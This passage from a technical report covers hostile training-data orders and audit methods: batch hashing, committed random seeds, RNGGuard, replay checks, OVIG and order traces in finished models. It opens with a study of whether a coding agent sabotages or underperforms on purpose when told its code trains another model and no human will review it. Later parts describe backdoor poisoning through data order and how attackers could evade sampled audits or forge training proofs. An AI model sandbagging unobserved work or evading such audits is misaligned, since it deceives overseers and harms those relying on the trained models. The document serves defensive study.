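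An early experiment tested whether Claude works differently when it is told that its code will train another model. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) describes the study, by the researcher Xinya Du. He gave the coding agent Claude Code the same tasks under three sets of instructions:

- the task alone;
- the task, with a note that the code would be used to train a new model;
- the same note, with the addition that no human would review the output.

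In one set of tasks, the agent had to make code for eight model architectures run faster than PyTorch's version while giving the same results. In the first round, its success rate was 92% with the task alone and 69% with the third set of instructions, and the average time rose from 608 to 865 seconds. In a larger repeat, the gap in success narrowed, and it was unclear whether the drop was real. The agent also did worse in the repeat when it knew only about the training than when it also expected no review. An agent that sabotaged work whenever it expected to get away with it should have shown the opposite pattern.

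The other test was closer to work on a data loader. Du planted a bug in the training code of nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, and Claude Code found the correct fix in all 81 attempts. It took 19% more turns when given the third set of instructions than when given only the task, but the median time hardly changed.

The result is mildly reassuring about the behaviour tested. If the 81 attempts were divided equally, each set of instructions got 27, and an agent that secretly failed one time in ten would still pass all 27 about 6% of the time. The test also covered only the repair of a single bug. An agent that reliably repairs someone else's bug might still write a faulty loader, on purpose or by accident.

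Reviewers would find it hard to tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one. Marin's weak permutation and SmolLM3's poorly mixed sequences were honest mistakes in code that ran without errors, and an agent could make the same mistakes. A person can also use an agent to carry out their own plan. By Tian's account, GPT wrote the program that stopped his colleague's tasks, but Tian decided to use it.

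### Who has had the necessary access

| Party | Case | What the party is known to have done | Evidence of a changed data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | ByteDance, 2024 | Interfered with colleagues' training | An accusation, which would amount to random omissions and repeats |
| Outside publisher of a package | PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | Ran code on users' machines and took files | None |
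| AI agents under test | Hugging Face and PyPI, 2026 | Broke into a dataset host; ran code on other people's systems | None known |
| AI coding agents | Anthropic, 2026 | Wrote most of a developer's merged code, with permission | None known |

There is no confirmed public case of anyone training a model on a hostile data order. Dataset publishers and storage operators could change the order without touching the training code, but they do not appear as attackers in any of the cases in this section.

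The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because companies rarely have to disclose incidents and an attack can go unnoticed. In the ByteDance sabotage, engineers reportedly searched for months because jobs crashed and losses jumped, and they found the altered sampler while examining a machine that kept failing. A malicious data order that caused neither crashes nor visible changes in the loss would have given them no reason to look.

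## Checking that the order was the intended one

An attacker's data order may cause no visible trouble, so developers need checks that run on every job. Most available checks can verify that the model received its examples in the planned order, but fewer can rule out tampering with the plan itself.

### Recording what the model receives

The simplest check is to record the examples in each global batch and compare them with the planned order, but its reliability depends on which program makes the record. An altered loader can log example 17, as planned, while passing example 42 to the model. Even an unaltered loader's log would not show that a storage operator had swapped examples.

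The developer can avoid both problems by recording the data in the code that runs the update:

1. Just before the model processes a sequence, the rank computes a hash of its tokens.
2. One process collects the hashes from all ranks and sorts them.
3. It hashes the sorted list, which gives one value for the global batch.

Sorting makes the value the same regardless of which rank processed which sequence. The check can ignore that assignment because it affects the update only through rounding. Swapping two sequences between batches changes the values for both batches. Böther and colleagues used hashes of global batches to confirm that Zephon kept the same order on different numbers of GPUs.

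Recording a hash of each batch takes little time or storage. A global batch of 448 sequences, each with 4,096 four-byte tokens, is 7.3 MB. Hashing it at 1 GB per second takes about 7 milliseconds, or 0.1 milliseconds if 64 ranks share the work. At 32 bytes per batch, the record of 100,000 updates is 3.2 MB.

An auditor then recomputes the intended order on a separate machine and compares the hashes. This would reveal an edited order file, a swap in storage, a rank with the wrong shuffle, or a loader that repeated data after a restart. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the shuffling code, because an altered sampler would reproduce the altered order.

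Some pipelines make the comparison harder. If a pipeline randomly crops images or packs text during training, the auditor has to repeat the same crops and packing to reproduce what the model received. In reinforcement learning, the examples do not exist before the run, so there is no complete order to recompute.

Storing each hash immediately on a machine where nobody can overwrite earlier entries prevents later changes to the record, but it doesn't stop someone who controls both the loader and the training step from sending false hashes.

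### Choosing the seed after the data

Even an honest and complete record does not reveal a seed search, such as an engineer's search for a seed that puts five chosen examples in the last tenth of an epoch. To rule this out, the developer has to give up the choice of seed:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the shuffling code, the mixture schedule and the settings. The announcement also names a public source of random numbers and a future time.
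2. At that time, the source publishes a random value.
3. The developer hashes the commitment and the random value together and uses the result as the seed.

The random value doesn't exist until the engineer can no longer change the data, the code or anything else that affects the order, so the engineer can't search for a convenient seed. The five examples are back to a single chance of 1 in 100,000. If the random value came first, the engineer could try harmless changes to the dataset, such as an extra space in one document, until one produced a convenient seed.

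Two published schemes leave some room for this kind of search. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, and $\circ$ joins the pieces. The formula is meant to stop a developer from training on one dataset and later claiming to have used another. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order, which would not fit the saved checkpoints. But the developer picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so that they can run several experiments on the same data. They can therefore search through as many seeds as with PyTorch's 32-bit seeding.

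*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that uses cryptographic proofs to audit a model without revealing its training data. To prevent attacks on the data order, it requires the trainer to commit to using verified randomness in the future. In a variant without outside randomness, the order comes from the Merkle root of the data. To compute a Merkle root, a program hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. The trainer can't choose the root directly but could make small edits to the data until the root produced a favorable order.

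Even if the seed comes from a public source, a developer could claim a technical fault, discard an inconvenient seed and start again. At one attempt a day, getting the five examples into the last tenth would take about 274 years on average, but a goal with odds of 1 in 20 would take about three weeks. If the developer has to publish every abandoned start, people will notice a long series of them.

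The developer also has to trust the public source. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency got a backdoored random number generator into an official standard, and how a widely used cryptography library then made it the default. Combining several independent sources reduces this risk, as long as no operator sees the others' values before publishing its own.

A public seed also lets outsiders predict the order, which could help a storage operator time an attack on the content. The developer can prevent this by including a secret number in the final hash. They publish a hash of the number in the first step, so they can't change it later, and reveal the number after training.

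Someone still has to read the mixture schedule and question anything unusual, such as forum posts that appear only in the last 1,000 updates, because committing to a plan does not make it harmless.

### Testing whether an order looks random

An auditor who can't recompute the order can look for signs that someone chose it, in the losses as well as in the mix of sources. The auditor can score each example by its loss under a small reference model, then average the scores in each batch. With random batches of 32, the standard deviation of the batch averages should be about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 18%, of the standard deviation of the individual scores. The 2021 regrouping attacks filled batches with examples of similar loss, so the averages would vary almost as much as the individual scores. Detecting orders that don't group examples this way requires other measurements.

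| Order | Measurement that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Batches from a single class or source | Number of examples from each class or source in a batch |
| Examples regrouped by loss | Variation in average loss between batches |
| Whole batches sorted from low to high loss | Correlation between average loss and position |
| Whole batches alternating between high and low loss | Difference between neighbouring batches |
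| A few chosen examples moved to the end | Position of those examples, if the auditor knows what they have in common |

Suppose a dataset contains a million websites with 250 documents each, and all 250 documents from one website are poisoned. The auditor counts how many documents from each website fall in the last half of the run. If an attacker has edited the order file to put all 250 poisoned documents there, their website will stand out, because the chance of a random shuffle doing this is about 1 in $2^{250}$.

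An exhaustive seed search would stand out too, because only about one website in four billion would by chance have a count as high as the best of all $2^{32}$ seeds gives. If the attacker searched only a million seeds, about one of the million honest websites would have a similar count, and the auditor could not tell it from the attacker's website. An attacker who spread the documents over 250 websites would pass this test whatever the order.

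### What RNGGuard checks

After surveying training frameworks, Prabhu and colleagues proposed RNGGuard in 2026, a tool that checks the random numbers instead of the finished order. It first scans a framework's source code for functions that depend on a short list of basic random functions. In PyTorch, the list includes `randperm`, which shuffles the data. When a training program starts, RNGGuard replaces the basic functions in memory with its own versions, so engineers don't have to rebuild PyTorch.

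The tool has two modes. Static mode enforces rules, such as using the operating system's randomness when a call doesn't specify a generator. Dynamic mode tests samples of 100 numbers and warns when a result is so unusual that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Even properly random numbers would therefore cause about one warning in every hundred tests.

The table gives the time for one epoch of training a small image network on CIFAR-10. The private training used DP-SGD, which needs many more random numbers.

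| | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 15 s | 55 s |
| Static mode | 22 s | About 64 s |
| Dynamic mode, before optimisation | 132 s | 571 s |
| Dynamic mode, testing every tenth sequence in the background | Not reported | 108 s |

The paper gives the static figure for private training as a 16.5% overhead. Preparing batches took up to 98% of the time in ordinary training, so the relative overhead would probably be smaller for a large model, which spends far more time on each update.

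RNGGuard would probably miss a sampler that shuffles correctly and then sorts the result by loss, because the sampler would call the right function and get random numbers from it. In a test by Prabhu and colleagues, RNGGuard detected a different kind of tampering, in which a function that sets a network's initial parameters drew them from the wrong distribution.

Tampering inside `randperm` could also be hard to notice. A reordered permutation still contains every number exactly once, so a test that only counts how often each number occurs will always pass. A test of the first 100 numbers would detect a list that begins 0, 1, 2, but probably not one sorted by loss, because low-loss examples are usually scattered through the dataset.

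If static mode takes a new seed from the operating system, it can also prevent an auditor from recomputing the order, unless the program records that seed.

### Replaying part of the run

Batch hashes are only as trustworthy as the code that computes them. An auditor can test the training itself by replay, which means loading a saved checkpoint, training on the batches that should have come next, and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. Jia and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as proof-of-learning, a way to settle who had trained a model.

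Honest replays rarely match exactly, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues accept a stretch of training if

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\hat{W}_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\big)}<\varepsilon$$

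$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the reported parameters at the start and end of the stretch, and $\hat{W}_i$ are the replayed parameters at the end. The formula compares the mismatch with the distance the parameters moved.

Researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. A forger who has stolen a model might look for an order of genuine batches that leads to the stolen parameters. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that this method was unlikely to succeed, which suggests that reordering gives an attacker only limited control over the final parameters. In another method, described in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024), the forger invents the checkpoints first and then constructs data to fit them. Fixing the data order in advance makes this harder, because the forger has to choose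 the data before knowing the parameters it will be used to update.

### A cheaper test based on memory

Choi and colleagues also proposed a test that requires no retraining. Language models do unusually well on text they have just been trained on. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's advantage on a given portion of its training text over unseen text was largest at the first checkpoint after it was trained on that portion.

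To test a claimed order, the auditor samples examples that should have appeared between two checkpoints. They measure how much the model's advantage on each example grew between those checkpoints, and count how many examples gained more than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order is unrelated to the real one, about half should exceed the median. If the true share above the median is 60%, a sample of 400 will contain about 240 such examples. With an unrelated order, a count of 240 or more would occur about once in 25,000 tries.

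Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training. But the test can only place an example within a stretch of 1,000 updates, so it can't detect reordering or regrouping inside that stretch. It also misses small additions of data that could plant a backdoor. The memory effect seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, so late changes may be harder to detect.

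### OVIG

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a replay scheme for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before training, the customer publishes the settings, including the seeds and the data order, along with commitments to the starting model and the dataset. The provider trains the model, saves checkpoints at fixed intervals and commits to them. After that, a public random value determines which intervals a committee will replay.

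The committee computes the gradient of the same batch at the provider's checkpoint and at its own replayed checkpoint. It then checks the differences against limits based on honest runs on ten GPU models. At most 0.433% of honest updates failed in the main tests, before the researchers tripled the limits for actual use.

They also tested an attacker who adds a second gradient to genuine updates to change chosen answers, with the added gradient made as strong as each check allows. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against OVIG and against a check based on the distance between parameters, as in proof-of-learning.

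| Check and model | Checkpoint every update | Every 10 | Every 100 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance, BERT-large | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Parameter distance, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 5 | 13 | 100 |
| Parameter distance, ResNet-152 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OVIG, all three models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B against a memory test modelled on the one by Choi and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to their full protocol, which also reruns suspicious stretches of training.

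Su and colleagues did not test reordering. In their closest test, a provider altered a single input token. When the committee checked individual updates, the differences were typically about 700 times the limit, so OVIG would probably detect examples regrouped into different batches. Swapping two whole batches within a 2,000-update interval would be harder to detect, because only the order-dependent term would differ, and it might stay within the limits for an interval that long.

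OVIG increased computation by 14.3% when a committee of five replayed 5% of the intervals, with checkpoints every 2,000 updates. The checkpoints for a run of a million updates took up 46.5 GiB, but the provider was training only 24.9 million parameters. If someone trained all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model and saved them at four bytes each, the same number of checkpoints would take up about 140 TB. AdamW stores two more numbers per parameter, and saving those too would raise the total to about 420 TB.

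An alternative is exact replay, which is possible if the provider records its rounding decisions. Su and colleagues estimate that this would require 4.75 times as much extra computation as OVIG and over 1,100 times as much storage. They also consider cryptographic proofs of training too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

OVIG discourages cheating with a deposit that the provider loses if the committee finds a deviation. The deposit has to reflect what the provider could gain by cheating, but a customer may not know what a hidden backdoor is worth to an attacker. The scheme also checks only that the provider followed the published order, so it offers no protection if one of the customer's own engineers rigged that order.

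### How much to replay

An auditor can compare every batch hash, but replaying every update would cost as much as the original run. If $m$ of $N$ batches are altered and the auditor checks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

The table gives the result for a run of 100,000 batches, assuming that the check always recognises an altered batch.

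| Altered batches | 1,000 checked | 5,000 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 55% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |

Both counts of altered batches come from the 2021 backdoor experiments. The auditor would have to check about 45,000 batches to have a 95% chance of catching five.

When the auditor replays long intervals, the chance of catching an attacker depends on how widely the altered batches are spread. With checkpoints every 2,000 updates, the run has 50 intervals, and replaying 5% means checking three of them. If the attacker scatters 80 altered batches at random, they will affect about 40 intervals, and the auditor will almost certainly replay at least one of these. If all 80 are in the same interval, the chance of replaying it is only 6%. An attacker who knows this will keep the changes close together. To counter this, the auditor can always replay the intervals where order is likely to matter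 most, such as the last ones before the learning rate gets very low, and choose the rest at random.

### Traces in the finished model

If nobody kept checkpoints or batch records, an investigator has only the finished model and perhaps the dataset. Language models retain faint traces of their training order, so the model may still hold evidence of an order-only attack, even though such an attack changes no examples.

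In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these traces to test whether one model was derived from another. They correlated the probability a model assigned to each training sequence with the sequence's position in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation except by chance.

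The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the researchers could use up to a million sequences, enough that chance alone usually produces a correlation of only about 0.001. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and in all but six cases the probability of such a strong result by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. Bergsma and colleagues had found that finished models did about as well on early batches as on unseen text, so the effect of training order can be detected across a whole run but not in a few batches.

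The order of the first epoch was still detectable in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training.

The method has already exposed an apparent mismatch between a model's documentation and its training. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated version of a text collection. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the model's behaviour with records of the training order for both versions and found that it matched the order for the version with duplicates. The probability of such a match arising by chance was $10^{-60}$.

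An investigator could use the same test on a suspected attack. If the model had been trained in a completely different order from the recorded one, the expected correlation would be missing. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, since heavy fine-tuning can also weaken the correlation.

Testing for a specific hostile order is harder, because the exact probabilities apply only to random shuffles. If someone sorted the data from high to low loss, the last examples would be easy ones, to which any competent model assigns high probability regardless of order. The investigator would have to compare the model with another trained on the same data in a different order.

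The test would usually miss a small change. If someone moved 250 documents in a dataset of a billion, a random sample of a million would contain at least one of them only about a quarter of the time.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for traces of training order inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to tell whether it had learned about a person in the first stage or the last. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even about people it had not been trained on. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring stages apart.

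After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. So an attacker may not be able to erase the trace completely by adding ordinary shuffled training at the end.

The classifier needs some examples whose timing is already known. The experiment distinguished whole stages of fine-tuning, not individual batches. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an investigator who can fine-tune a model might be able to recover information about the order of its pretraining data, but they did not try it. Neither they nor Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a model trained on an order chosen by an attacker.
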